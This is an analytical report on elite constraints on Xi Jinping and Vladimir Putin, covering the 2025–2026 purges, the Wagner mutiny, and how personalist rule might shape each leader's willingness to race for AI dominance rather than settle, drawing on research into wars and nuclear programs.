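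In January 2026 the Ministry of National Defense announced an investigation of Zhang and of Liu Zhenli, chief of staff of the commission's Joint Staff Department. The Party and the state each have a Central Military Commission, normally with the same members. The two men lost their seats on the state commission in August, according to Easy Mandarin News' *Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli Expelled from the Party and the Military* (2026). On 21 September the Politburo approved their expulsion from the Party. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) lists the charges, which included forming "self-serving cliques," disloyalty to the Party and taking huge bribes in return for promotions. The authorities published no evidence and handed the cases to military prosecutors.

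These removals left only Xi and Zhang Shengmin on the Party's commission. Zhang had become known for running the military's discipline inspections.

The Central Committee met from 26 to 29 October 2026 for its fifth plenum, or full meeting, since the last congress. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) gives the attendance as 162 full members and 117 alternates, who can attend but not vote. The 2022 congress had elected 205 and 171, so about a quarter of that number were missing. Purges account for much of the gap, though some people had died or were ill and some alternates had moved up to full membership. *The Fifth Plenum* (Hu, 2026), an article in a magazine critical of the Party, cites the China analyst Bill Bishop's finding that attendance was the lowest since 1968, during the Cultural Revolution, among plenums with published figures.

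Attendance at the plenum a year earlier was already the lowest of the post-Mao period, with 168 full members and 147 alternates present. Chen (2026) found in *China's Fourth Plenum 2025* that 27 of the 37 missing full members came from the military, which had only 42 seats.

The October plenum confirmed 33 expulsions. The communiqué's full Chinese text lists 17 civilians and 16 officers, and Caixin counted 24 full members of the Central Committee among them. That is more full members than Xi's campaign brought down in its first five years. The officers included Zhong Shaojun, who had been Xi's personal aide since Xi was a provincial leader and later ran the military commission's office. The civilians included Ma Xingrui, a Politburo member, and Jin Zhuanglong, a former head of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees much of China's AI and chip industry.

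The plenum promoted ten alternates to full membership and passed over five who ranked above them. It also added Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, but the communiqué mentions no new members of the military commission. *China’s Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* (Loo, 2026) reports that observers widely expect Xi to seek a fourth term at the 2027 congress. He would be 79 when that term ended.

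### Does anything still limit Xi?

Shirk argued as early as 2018 that Xi was taking China back to personal dictatorship. After Mao's death, Deng and his colleagues had introduced fixed terms, retirement ages and regular meetings to prevent a second Mao, and two leaders in a row had stepped down peacefully. Shirk considered these rules a real achievement that Xi dismantled. One example is how the Party picks its leaders. In 2007 and 2012 the Central Committee held secret, advisory straw polls before choosing the top leadership. In 2017 Xi replaced the polls with interviews, 57 of which he conducted himself. An official who might have voted against Xi's candidate in a secret poll would find it much harder to object to Xi in person.

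Fewsmith agrees that Xi has far more personal power than his predecessors but doubts that there were ever strong rules for him to break. He argues that a real institution binds leaders even when that is inconvenient for them, which requires someone else to enforce it, and China has no such enforcer. Hu succeeded Jiang smoothly because Deng had chosen him years before, and Jiang then packed the Standing Committee with his own followers and kept command of the military for two more years. Earlier leaders were limited by the strength of their rivals. A leader who wants to be secure therefore has to put his own people in charge of critical areas such as Party personnel, the police, the intelligence service and the armed forces.

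Shirk and Fewsmith disagree mainly about the past, but their dispute affects what to expect next. If Deng's rules once restrained leaders, the Party might someday restore them. If only rivals restrained leaders, Xi will stay unrestrained until someone else builds comparable power, which he has every reason to prevent.

Others have argued that the Party still limits Xi. Gueorguiev rejects the assumption that a stronger leader must mean a weaker party. The Party allowed Xi to create his new committees, and in 2018 he had not taken over the discipline commission or other bodies that his colleagues ran. Wright's statistical study, *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, also finds that party dominance and personalism are separate dimensions of dictatorship, so a country can in principle have a lot of both. But a strong party can be a tool for its leader as well as a check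 on him. The examples of restraint that Gueorguiev and Shirk gave in 2018 are also less convincing now, because Xi has since dropped the retirement age when it suited him and removed the rival networks from the Standing Committee.

The Party still follows its procedures. The Politburo had to approve Zhang Youxia's expulsion and the Central Committee had to confirm it, nine months after the investigation began. These steps would limit Xi's power if either body could have refused, but the plenum confirmed every case on the list, and its members had just seen what happened to colleagues accused of disloyalty.

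Some scholars see the purges as a sign of weakness. In *The Personalist Republic of China*, Wen argues that Xi's centralized rule conceals fragility, because loyalty to him now outweighs collective decision-making and the needs of the organization. Shirk also calls Xi's insecurity "glaring." She points to a compulsory documentary for Party members that blames the Soviet collapse on disloyal top leaders rather than the public.

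Confident and frightened rulers both purge people they distrust, so it is hard to tell their purges apart. But a confident ruler should need fewer purges once his rivals are gone, and Xi's have increased. Many of the recent victims were men he had promoted himself. He may have discovered real plots, or corruption that had damaged the army, or he may trust fewer people as he gets older. None of these explanations suggests that he feels safe. However, he flew to Washington to meet Trump within three days of Zhang's expulsion. A ruler who expected a coup would probably have stayed at home, since Khrushchev's colleagues made their final preparations to remove him in 1964 while he was on holiday by the Black Sea.

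A powerful ruler can still be insecure. If he has frightened everyone around him, he can't tell who is loyal, so he purges more people to be safe. Gueorguiev worried in 2018 that fear of speaking out would make the leadership worse at foreseeing problems.

The 2027 congress should provide some evidence of whether the Party still limits Xi. If it does, he might have to accept a successor-in-waiting, or a few Standing Committee members who don't owe him their careers. A personal dictator could avoid both. If Fewsmith is right, rules about age and terms matter less than who holds the critical posts and whether any one person other than Xi controls several of them. A known case of Xi's colleagues blocking an appointment or policy he wanted would be better evidence than any of this, but outsiders know of no clear example since 2012. Xi probably feels secure if he fills the empty seats on the military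 commission with capable commanders and keeps them there for years, and probably feels insecure if he leaves the seats empty or keeps replacing the occupants.

### Who could punish Xi

On paper, the Central Committee could elect a different general secretary. About 103 of its 205 full members, a majority, would have to agree to do so without anyone warning Xi. If each person who knew of the plan had a 10% chance of reporting it, a group of five would stay undetected 59% of the time, but a group of 103 would have about one chance in 50,000. Even at 1% each, the larger group would be found out almost two times in three. Any serious attempt would therefore have to start with a handful of people, who would need control of the guards around the leadership before they asked the full committee to approve what they had done.

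The other six members of the Politburo Standing Committee are close enough to Xi to try to depose him, but they owe their positions to him and none of them commands troops. The generals do command troops, but Xi has removed five of the six who sat with him on the Central Military Commission in 2022, and the one who remains made his career investigating other officers. The security services watch the rest of the elite and would have the best chance of acting against Xi in secret, which is presumably why he supervises them so closely. Retired leaders used to matter as well, but Jiang Zemin died in 2022, and Hu Jintao, now 83, last drew wide attention when attendants led him out of that year's party congress on camera.

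The Party has removed sitting leaders before. Hua Guofeng lost power between 1978 and 1981, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989. In each case Deng and other veterans had more real power than the man who held the title, and nobody has that kind of power over Xi. Mao is the closer comparison. His Great Leap Forward caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people, yet his colleagues did no more to him than take over much of the management of the economy. He remained chairman of the Party and turned on them a few years later. Liu Shaoqi, once his designated successor, died in detention in 1969. The elite moved against Mao's closest allies only in October 1976, a month after his death.

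Xi has also survived failures of his own. He had identified himself with strict Covid-19 controls, which the government abruptly abandoned in December 2022 after street protests. It had done little to prepare for the wave of infections that followed. Three months later, the legislature unanimously gave him a third term as president. A long property slump has not visibly threatened him either.

Xi could probably survive losing the AI race more easily than those failures. Unlike a lost war, it might have no obvious date. American models could pull further ahead each year while Chinese factories and hospitals still got better ones of their own, and censors could keep the comparison out of the news. Officials who wanted to blame Xi would need an event that everyone noticed at once, such as an American system disabling Chinese networks or making China's nuclear weapons useless. That would also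 threaten the whole elite, who might either rally behind Xi or decide that he had to go.

The purges could make punishment more likely. An official who expects to be arrested has little to lose by joining a plot, and Xi has given many officials reason to expect it. Sinkkonen reports that Geddes and her colleagues find that dictators who gather a lot of personal power in their first three years are much more likely to stay in office, but that personalization makes party-based regimes less durable. The first finding matters more for Xi's own calculation, since much of the harm from a less durable regime would fall on whoever comes after him.

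Xi would have perhaps a 10% chance of losing office to his own elite within a few years of losing an AI race. The chance might be 5% if China fell behind slowly and 25% after a sudden public humiliation. These figures are judgments, and they exclude the risk that a victorious foreign power would remove him. Age is probably a bigger threat to him than his colleagues are. An ordinary man of 73 in a rich country has very roughly a 15% chance of dying within five years, though Xi has better doctors than most.

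An unpopular settlement looks even less dangerous. The most likely opponents would be military officers and the officials in charge of technology, particularly if the terms let foreigners inspect Chinese data centers or kept China permanently in second place. But Xi would decide what the public heard about the terms, and the purges have hit both groups hard. Suppose he had a 3% chance of losing office because of a settlement. With d at 0.1 and the bonus for victory at 0.5, as before, the formula puts his break-even chance of winning at about 12%. It is 4% at d = 0.05 and 29% at d = 0.25. All three are well below the 58% for a ruler whose elite can punish him.

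## How personal Putin's power is

China's Central Committee could, at least on paper, choose another leader, but Putin faces no such body. He belongs to no party, and parliament can remove him only by charging him with treason or another grave crime and getting two high courts to agree. Anyone who wanted to punish him for a failure would probably have to break the rules, with help from people he appointed.

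### The people around Putin

The core of the Russian elite numbers 200 to 300 people, according to *Loyal but Powerless* (Prokopenko, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study based on several dozen interviews with officials and managers. Prokopenko calls them *nobiles*, after the inner circle of the Roman Republic, because they have access to Putin but little influence over him. In 2022 they still ran budgets and appointments, and they knew how much Russia depended on imports and on reserves held in the West, but they had no say in the decision to go to war. Officials have a reason to tell an interviewer that they were powerless, but their behavior since then mostly supports their account.

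The siloviki, officials drawn from the security services and the military, are the only members of this elite who command armed men. They include Alexander Bortnikov, who took over the FSB, the domestic security service, in 2008, and Viktor Zolotov, a former bodyguard of Putin's. They rely on Putin for their posts and for protection from one another, since the rival services can open criminal cases against each other's people. The Moscow Times (2019) traces their dominance to the annexation of Crimea in 2014, which made confrontation with the West central to Russian policy.

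The heads of state companies control a great deal of money, but Putin can take that control away with a single decree. Igor Sechin of the oil company Rosneft worked for Putin in St. Petersburg in the 1990s, and Sergei Chemezov of the arms conglomerate Rostec knew him in Dresden, where both served in the 1980s. Technocrats such as Elvira Nabiullina at the central bank have expertise but no troops, and they need Putin to protect them from the siloviki. His friends Yuri Kovalchuk, a banker, and Arkady Rotenberg, a former judo partner, grew rich under his rule, Rotenberg largely through state contracts. Western sanctions have made it harder for them to move that wealth abroad.

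Some posts now go to relatives. In 2024 Putin made Anna Tsivilyova, the daughter of his cousin, a deputy defense minister, and Kovalchuk's son became head of the state audit office. They would have particular reason to fear a new president, who might give their posts to his own friends and relatives.

### How he took power from them

Putin was much weaker when he became president in 2000 than he is now. In an interview with the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist Christopher Carothers describes a series of corrupt bargains in which Putin gave powerful people control over parts of the state and they gave him more power. In July 2000 Putin let the country's business magnates know that they could keep their fortunes if they stayed out of politics. Two who owned television channels, Vladimir Gusinsky and Boris Berezovsky, went into exile. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then Russia's richest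 man, kept financing opposition parties. Police arrested him in October 2003, he spent ten years in prison, and most of his oil company ended up with Rosneft.

Putin abolished direct elections of regional governors in 2004, and although they returned in 2012, the Kremlin largely decides who can win. In 2016 he created the National Guard, which reports directly to him, and put Zolotov in charge of it. A constitutional amendment in 2020, proposed in parliament by Valentina Tereshkova, erased the terms he had already served so that he could run twice more. In *The Rise of Personalism in Russia*, Bederke (2020) writes that this in effect made him president for life. The amendment also ended speculation about who would succeed him in 2024, so officials had less reason to align themselves with anyone else.

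Geddes, Wright and Frantz class Russia as a personalist regime throughout this period, but their yearly scores stop in 2010 and therefore miss the National Guard, the new constitution and the war. Their eight questions give a rough idea of the change:

| Question | Putin in 2000 | Putin in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does he personally control the security apparatus? | Partly | Yes |
| Has he created a paramilitary force loyal to himself? | No | Yes |
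| Does he decide who sits on the party's executive committee? | No | Yes |
| Does that committee merely approve his decisions? | No | Yes |
| Does he personally control appointments to high office? | Partly | Yes |
| Did he create a new ruling party? | No | Yes |
| Does he control military promotions? | Yes | Yes |
| Does he purge officers? | No | Yes |

Putin now gets eight yes answers, compared with five and probably a sixth for Xi. The questions about the party make the difference look larger than it is, because United Russia, founded in 2001, exists mainly to win elections and never had much power for Putin to take.

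Xavier Márquez's *An index of personal power* finds that legislative and judicial constraints on Russia's leader grew until Putin took office and then shrank. V-Dem's *Personalist Autocracy on the Rise* puts Russia close to the maximum on an index of how far power is concentrated in one person. *Rise of Personalist Rule in Russia* (Tai 2022) uses V-Dem's measure of leader worship and dates the start of its peak to 2014, when Putin annexed Crimea.

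Researchers disagree about when Putin became dominant. *The move to one-man rule in China and beyond* (Lowy Institute, 2017), by the creators of the eight-question index, already called him a highly personalized autocrat. But *Personalization and Elite Rhetoric* (Baturo and Khokhlov, 2025) considers his personalism relatively weak until 2020 and 2022, compared with that of most Central Asian presidents. Both descriptions may be accurate, since courts and parliament can stop restraining a ruler years before his own colleagues do.

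Baturo and Khokhlov also studied more than 1,000 annual speeches that regional governors gave between 2007 and 2023. Governors mentioned Putin more often after the arrest of prominent officials in their regions and when his poll ratings rose. Economic growth and oil prices made no clear difference. Governors apparently treat his popularity as a sign of how long he will stay in power, so a collapse in his ratings might weaken their loyalty sooner than a recession would.

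Since 2022 Putin has also broken the bargain of 2000. Prosecutors have taken companies worth trillions of rubles from private owners, on grounds including corruption, foreign residence and faults in 1990s privatizations. The state seized Rolf, the largest car dealer, and sold it to Umar Kremlev, a boxing official with Kremlin connections. In 2023 it took over the Russian business of the French food company Danone and put a nephew of the Chechen leader, Ramzan Kadyrov, in charge. These seizures reward loyal people and show other owners that staying out of politics no longer guarantees they can keep their property.

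### The decision to invade Ukraine

On 21 February 2022 Putin gathered his Security Council in front of television cameras to discuss recognizing two separatist "republics" in eastern Ukraine. Some members thought the question was open. Prokopenko describes the scene in *Pourquoi les élites russes ne se retournent-elles pas contre Poutine ?* ("Why Don't Russian Elites Turn Against Putin?", 2026). Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, supported giving the West one last chance. Putin interrupted, asked whether he "would support" recognition or did support it, and demanded a plain yes or no. Naryshkin became so flustered that he endorsed annexing the two territories, which was not on the agenda. Putin laughed a little and told him to sit down.

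The invasion began three days later. According to a *Financial Times* investigation, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov learned of it only a few hours in advance. The central bank was evidently unprepared too, since it had left roughly $300 billion of reserves where Western governments could freeze them. Putin had spent much of the pandemic in isolation, and visitors often had to quarantine for days before seeing him.

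The FSB's Fifth Service, then under Sergei Beseda, was responsible for intelligence on Ukraine. It had recruited Ukrainians to help run the country after the government fell, and it encouraged the Kremlin to expect a quick collapse. But *The Washington Post* later reported that just before the war, a polling firm working with the FSB had found that more than four in five Ukrainians would regard Russian troops as occupiers, and only 2% as liberators. It isn't clear whether Putin saw these figures, but he could have read a similar warning in a Russian military weekly. Three weeks before the invasion, a retired colonel, Mikhail Khodaryonok, predicted there that Ukrainians would fight and that there would be no quick victory.

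Orders captured by Ukrainian forces showed that Russia had planned to win in about ten days. On the third morning of the invasion, the state news agency RIA Novosti published, apparently by accident, an essay celebrating victory. Fear of contradicting Putin probably contributed to this misjudgment, but it can't be the whole explanation, because American intelligence agencies, whose analysts had no reason to fear him, also thought Kyiv might fall within days.

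The officials who had been wrong suffered little. Despite early rumors of his arrest, Beseda stayed in his post until 2024, and in March 2025 Putin sent him to negotiate with the Americans in Riyadh. Sergei Shoigu remained defense minister for more than two years after the failed advance on Kyiv and then became secretary of the Security Council. People who complained did worse. General Ivan Popov lost his command in 2023 after telling his superiors that his men lacked artillery support and rest, and a court later sent him to prison for fraud. Officials who have seen this have good reason to keep bad news to themselves, including bad news about language models.

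Putin himself suffered no visible political consequences from the failure of his original plan. This is evidence about d, the chance that his elite would remove him after a defeat. Putin had a 20% chance of surviving the failure if d was 0.8, and a 90% chance if d was 0.1. An observer who initially thought these two values equally likely would now give 0.1 a probability of 82%. But Russia has not lost the war, and some people may be waiting to see how it ends before they judge him.

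### The Wagner mutiny

Yevgeny Prigozhin, a caterer who had become rich from state contracts, ran Wagner, a mercenary force that fought some of the bloodiest battles in Ukraine. In June 2023 the defense ministry ordered all such forces to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Prigozhin's control of Wagner. On the night of 23 June he sent his men back into Russia, demanding the removal of the defense minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov.

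By morning Wagner had occupied the headquarters in Rostov-on-Don from which the army was directing much of the war. Prigozhin sat in the courtyard arguing with a deputy defense minister while residents brought his men food. Another column drove north toward Moscow and, by Prigozhin's account, came within 200 kilometers of the capital. It shot down several helicopters and a command plane, killing around a dozen airmen. Most army units, police and National Guard troops along the route did not try to stop it, though officials dug up highways to slow it.

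Putin went on television and called the mutiny treason. Governors and members of parliament declared their loyalty, though some waited several hours, and no minister or senior commander publicly joined Prigozhin. That evening Prigozhin turned back under a deal announced by Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko. Prosecutors dropped the charges, and five days later Putin received Prigozhin and his commanders in the Kremlin. On 23 August Prigozhin died when his plane crashed northwest of Moscow. Western officials suspect he was assassinated, which the Kremlin denies.

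Some observers concluded that the elite will not defend Putin, others that it will not remove him. The mutiny supports both conclusions, and a simple calculation shows why they are compatible. Suppose an official who joins a revolt gains 20% on top of everything he now has if it succeeds, and loses everything if it fails. If x is the chance of success, he joins only if 0.2x is greater than 1 − x, which means x must exceed 83%. If he openly defends the ruler instead, he might gain 10% if the ruler survives and would lose everything if he doesn't, so he defends him only if x is below about 9%. Between those two thresholds, he does best to stay at home and say as little as possible.

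The numbers are invented, but officials did behave roughly like this. So Putin's safety depends on what each official expects the others to do. Most officials would ignore an ordinary failure, but a revolt that suddenly looked certain to succeed could gain support quickly.

The mutiny was also an imperfect test of whether elites would punish Putin. Prigozhin came from outside the security services, had quarreled with much of the high command and said he was not trying to overthrow Putin. Officials who would never have followed him might follow a respected general or the head of the FSB. But Putin has since made such a revolt harder. The army and other agencies absorbed most of Wagner, the National Guard gained the right to heavy weapons, and investigators arrested several senior defense officials in 2024.

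### The strains of 2026

Frantz and Kendall-Taylor wrote in *Personalist Strongmen* (2023) that the war had made Putin's hold on power less secure. He has stayed in power for almost four years since then, but 2026 has been difficult for him. Fischer's *Noch eine Scheinwahl in Russland* ("Another Sham Election in Russia", 2026) describes a front that barely moves, Ukrainian strikes deep inside Russia, a weak economy and a worsening public mood. Fuel shortages and internet disruptions contributed to rare criticism over the summer, according to Ynet's *Putin's grip shows new signs of strain as war pressures mount* (2026).

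The state is short of money. The Moscow Times' *Russia Says No Budget Crisis Despite Deficit Exceeding Annual Target* (2026) puts the deficit for the first five months of the year above 6 trillion rubles, or $83.5 billion. By the end of July, the deficit was almost twice the original full-year target and the government was paying up to 17% interest on its bonds, according to ABC News' *Russia's wartime economy faces long-term erosion from debt and military spending* (2026). Economists quoted in that article still don't expect an imminent collapse, partly because the war in Iran has raised oil prices. BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, forecast in October that Russia's economy would grow by about 1% this year and 0.5% in 2027, and that Russia could still finance the war.

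Members of the elite have started to complain in public. According to the Ukrainian site Glavnoe, German Gref, the head of Sber, said on 30 June that he didn't think anyone in the country worried about anything except a quick end to the fighting. The Russian newspaper *Vedomosti* reports that the same day he compared the economic situation to life in a concentration camp and said the planning horizon was close to zero.

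Foreign media made Gref's remarks sound more rebellious. Lrytas' *Rusijos elitas praranda kantrybę* (2026) ("Russia's Elite Is Losing Patience"), from Lithuania, says Gref demanded an end to the war and accused the Kremlin of deliberately wrecking the economy. It adds that the fertilizer billionaire Andrei Melnichenko spoke out a few weeks later and that insiders were moving money abroad. An unnamed NATO source told the Ukrainian channel 24 that the elite increasingly blames Putin personally for the war. These sources may be right, but Ukraine and its supporters have an interest in spreading stories of a split, and Gref's own words sound more exasperated than rebellious. His remarks were still a warning sign, because he has worked with Putin since the 1990s and chooses his words carefully.

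Discontent among the elite is also not new. Van Bladel (2025), writing for the Egmont Institute in Brussels, interpreted Gref's earlier warnings about stagnation, which Putin contradicted, as a sign of a split in the elite. Experts whom the Clingendael Institute consulted in August and September 2025 nevertheless rated the regime's strength and stability at 7.3 out of 10. OSW (2026), a Polish research center, attributes the regime's stability to propaganda, repression and the money that parts of the elite make from the war. Putin's approval rating, which the governors watch closely, has fallen in recent months but is still higher than before the invasion.

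Putin's colleagues do not seem to be forcing him to compromise. *Putin increasingly confident of military victory in Ukraine* (Rustamova and Amos, 2026) reports that in October, officials in regular contact with him said he expected heavier air attacks to make Kyiv give way within months. One senior official thought the war could be over by winter. CIA director John Ratcliffe expects Ukraine to hold its positions through the cold months and doubts that Putin will negotiate before spring 2027, according to *Путін навряд чи піде на переговори раніше весни 2027 року* (Kostenko, 2026). If Ratcliffe is right, Putin is again overestimating his chances in Ukraine, and the officials who brief him either share his optimism or don't dare to correct it.

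### Who gains from Russian AI

The people in charge of Russian AI belong to this elite, and most of them benefit from a national AI drive whether or not Russia catches up. Gref has spent years turning Sber from a savings bank into a technology company. Putin's demand for sovereign models protects Sber's GigaChat from foreign competition and brings in government customers. It also gives Gref, a liberal economist in a wartime government, a project that Putin likes.

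Yandex's current owners have even more reason to please him. The company's founder, Arkady Volozh, called the invasion "barbaric" in 2023 from his home in Israel. In July 2024 its Dutch parent company sold the Russian business for about $5.4 billion, after the government insisted on a discount of at least half. The buyers were Yandex managers, a fund linked to the oil company Lukoil and several lesser-known businessmen. They own one of Russia's most valuable companies at a time when prosecutors are seizing others, so being useful to the state gives them some protection.

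Presidential staff are gaining control over other organizations' budgets. After the Kremlin meeting on AI in April 2026, Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development* (2026) described a new commission of Kremlin, government, business and outside experts, whose work ranges from education to military AI. Putin also wants state corporations and the defense sector to contribute resources. Chemezov's Rostec, which makes much of Russia's military equipment, is likely to be among the beneficiaries.

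The security services want AI for surveillance. Moscow police already use face recognition in the metro to find protesters and men avoiding the draft, and since September 2023 the FSB has had the right to access taxi companies' databases, including Yandex's, around the clock. The security services can get most of what they want from models a year or two behind the best. They would be the most likely opponents of any agreement that let foreigners inspect Russian data centers.

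Putin's family also has a stake in AI. His younger daughter, Katerina Tikhonova, runs Innopraktika, a development foundation that works with state companies, and in 2020 she took charge of a new AI institute at Moscow State University. The United States sanctioned her in 2022, describing her as a technology executive whose work supports the Russian government and defense industry. An AI drive brings money and standing to institutions like hers, though there is little sign that she shapes national AI policy.

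None of these people needs Russia to dominate AI. Gref and Yandex might prefer a settlement if it let them buy advanced chips legally again, but they cannot force Putin to accept one. The siloviki might be able to, but they have the least to gain from it.

### What a lost race or a settlement could cost him

Russia is already so far behind in AI that most Russians would hardly notice if it lost the race. Putin can keep announcing sovereign models, and officials can keep demonstrating them. If Russia simply fell further behind, the chance that his own elite would remove him over it is perhaps 3%.

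Putin would be in more danger if AI led to a visible military setback. Ukrainian drones with better software might break the front, or an American system might make Russia's nuclear weapons useless. The siloviki would have failed at their own jobs and might want someone to blame, and each official would be watching the others for signs of a move against Putin. The chance of his removal might then be 30%. If one lost race in four ended in such a setback, the average would be about 10%, the same as for Xi, but with a wider gap between the risk after a quiet failure and the risk after a disastrous one. Like Xi's figures, these are judgments, and they leave out removal by a foreign power.

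An AI settlement would be safer still, with perhaps a 2% chance of costing him his office. It would matter far less to the army and to nationalists than a compromise over Ukraine, and state television would call it a victory. With the bonus for victory at 0.5 as before, Putin's break-even chance of winning is about 13%. It falls to 2% if he expects only the quiet failure and rises to 35% if he expects the disastrous one.

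Russia's real chance of AI dominance is probably below the lowest of these figures. But if Putin expects a quiet failure, the choice between racing and settling makes almost no difference to him personally. At a 1% chance of winning, racing is worth 0.975 to him and settling is worth 0.98. If foreign inspections raised the danger of a settlement from 2% to 3%, he would do better to refuse it, even though Russia would almost certainly lose the race.

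Xi has less to fear from a single armed challenger than Putin does, because his party's networks run through every military unit and he has removed nearly all the commanders who could have led one. But the party existed before Xi and will need a leader after him, so its members can imagine replacing him without losing the system they depend on. Putin's elite has no such organization. If he died or resigned, the prime minister would become acting president, and the siloviki, the state companies and Putin's friends would have to fight over who kept what. Their fear of that fight protects him as long as they think he can win or at least hold on. If they came to think he was about to lose power, the same fear would give each of them a reason to change sides before the others did.

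## Whether elites who can punish a ruler make him more cautious

The estimated break-even chance of winning was about 12% for Xi and 13% for Putin, compared with 58% for a ruler whose elite can punish him. The gap depends on the assumption that rulers who can survive failure take bigger gambles. Nobody can test that assumption on AI races because the only one so far isn't over, but political scientists have tested it on wars and nuclear weapons programs.

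Personal rule might lead to risk-taking in three ways. First, a ruler whose colleagues can't remove him has less to fear from failure, which the model already includes as a low d. Second, men who crave power and status may be the most likely to become personalist rulers. They would put a high value on coming first (a large g, the bonus for victory) and might race even if their colleagues could punish them. Third, frightened subordinates may hide bad news, so that the ruler overestimates p, his chance of winning, or underestimates q, the risk of a fatal accident.

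If rulers gamble because they feel safe, a stronger elite would restrain them, though it would do less to restrain a man who badly wants to come first. If rulers gamble because they are badly informed, a foreign government might change a ruler's mind by showing him what his own officials have left out.

### Starting wars and smaller disputes

The political scientist Jessica Weeks has done much of the research on this question. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), she sorts dictatorships by whether one man dominates the regime and by whether soldiers or civilians run it. In a "machine," a civilian elite shares control, and in a "junta," a group of officers does. A "boss" is a civilian who dominates his regime, and a "strongman" is a military man who does. She then compares how often each type started military disputes with other countries, from threats to full invasions, between 1946 and 1999.

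Machines were no more belligerent overall than democracies. Bosses and strongmen started more disputes than machines, and so did juntas.

The contrast between machines and bosses supports the idea that elites restrain rulers, since civilians run both and the main difference is whether insiders can remove the leader. But the officers in a junta can remove their leader too, and juntas still start many disputes. Weeks explains this by arguing that officers are less skeptical of force than civilians. In April 1982 Argentina's junta, under General Leopoldo Galtieri, seized the Falkland Islands from Britain, even though his fellow officers could remove him if he failed. They did so within days of Argentina's surrender that June, and a military court later sentenced him to 12 years in prison for his conduct of the war.

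Fear of an elite makes a ruler cautious only if the elite is itself cautious. If the siloviki gained more power over Putin, he would probably be more afraid of failing, but also more afraid of compromising.

Territorial threats may also explain the finding about juntas. Armies are more likely to take power in states that face such threats, and those states get into more disputes whoever runs them. When an analysis controls for the threats, the link between military rule and starting conflicts can disappear. The finding about personalist rulers could have the same problem if dangerous surroundings help one man gather power.

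Weeks's comparison can't separate the effect of a ruler's safety from that of his character either, because she expects personalist rulers to be both less constrained and more willing to use force. Colgan and Weeks, in *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict* (2014), get a little closer by looking only at countries that have had revolutions. Revolutions tend to bring aggressive leaders to power, and they often end in personalist rule, which keeps those leaders there. Revolutions that ended in personalist rule were significantly more likely to lead to international conflict than those that produced other kinds of government. Since most revolutionary leaders are presumably ambitious, the difference suggests that weak constraints matter in themselves. But the most ruthless revolutionaries may also be the most likely to establish personal rule, in which case character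 would explain this result too.

A leader's character does seem to matter. Leaders who once took part in a rebellion are significantly more likely than others to pursue nuclear weapons, apparently because they prize independence and distrust allies. Neither Xi nor Putin fits this type. Xi spent decades climbing the Party hierarchy, and Boris Yeltsin's circle picked Putin in 1999 partly because he seemed loyal. Both men later chose to remove term limits, so they evidently care a great deal about staying in office. But a leader can want to stay in office without much wanting his country to outrank all others.

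China's place in Weeks's categories also matters. *Checks and Balances*, an online textbook chapter that reanalyzes her data, cites contemporary China as a good example of a non-democracy with several centers of power. That description fit China under Hu Jintao, when the regime was probably a machine. After the purges of the high command and the Central Committee, Xi looks more like a boss, so the reassuring finding about machines no longer applies to him.

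### The pursuit of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel to AI than wars are, because both are expensive technologies that can seem to make their owners safer but alarm everyone else. Most earlier studies found that democracies and autocracies were about equally likely to seek nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks (2012), in *Making it Personal*, argue that those studies missed a large effect by treating all autocracies alike.

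Some scholars think personalist rulers have especially strong reasons to want nuclear weapons, which can deter foreign powers from overthrowing the regime. A conventional army could also do that, but a competent one needs generals with real authority, who might turn on the ruler. Saddam Hussein so feared a coup that he restricted communication between his senior officers, which made it almost impossible for them to plan or train together. A nuclear program gives military power to scientists, who can't seize the government by force. Personalist rulers also have fewer colleagues who could object to the cost. North Korea began spending heavily on its program while its people starved, and by one estimate it was later spending $700 million a year on nuclear weapons, nearly 2% of its economy.

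Way and Weeks test the argument with data from 1946 to 2009. They measure personal rule with eight questions similar to those applied to Xi and Putin earlier in this report. Historians disagree about when some nuclear programs began, so Way and Weeks run every analysis twice, once with Singh and Way's dates and once with Jo and Gartzke's.

| | Singh and Way's dates | Jo and Gartzke's dates |
|---|---|---|
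| Share of years in which personalist regimes pursued nuclear weapons | 7.0% | 5.4% |
| The same share for all other regimes | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds of pursuit under personalist rule, relative to other regimes | 4.95 times | 6.11 times |
| Number of programs started | 17 | 15 |

The odds come from models that allow for a country's income, material power and number of neighbors, and leave out the smallest economies. At these low probabilities, multiplying the odds by 4.95 is nearly the same as multiplying the probability by 4.95. It would turn a 2% chance of pursuing the bomb into about 9%.

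These figures count every year of a program, and by Singh and Way's dates Libya alone spent more than 30 years trying and failing to build a bomb. Personalist regimes might score high because their programs last longer. To check, Way and Weeks also estimate how likely a country without a program is to start one in a given year. In the first of these models, a personalist regime is about 2.5 times as likely to start one as other regimes are. If other regimes had a 0.2% chance of starting each year, personalist ones would have about 0.5%. Over 20 years, the chances would be about 4% and nearly 10%.

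This second result is more relevant to a decision to race, but weaker. Depending on the version of the model, the probability of seeing so large a difference by chance is between 2% and 9%, and researchers usually want less than 5%. The result is weak because so few countries have ever started a nuclear program. If personalist regimes made up a quarter of the record and started 8 of the 17 programs, they would be 2.7 times as likely as other regimes to start one. If historians decided that two of those eight rulers were not personalists, the ratio would fall to 1.6.

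Historians disagree about such cases. Way and Weeks don't count Iran as personalist even under Ayatollah Khomeini, though many scholars would. Jo and Gartzke count Sweden and Yugoslavia as having had full weapons programs and leave out Egypt and Libya, while Singh and Way do the opposite. Reassuringly, the main result holds with both sets of dates, and also when North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya are dropped one at a time. But Mark Bell, in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016), tested many factors from this literature and found that most do little to help predict which states will seek the bomb. *Making It Personal* (2014), the published version of Way and Weeks's study, makes the same case about personalist rulers as the draft.

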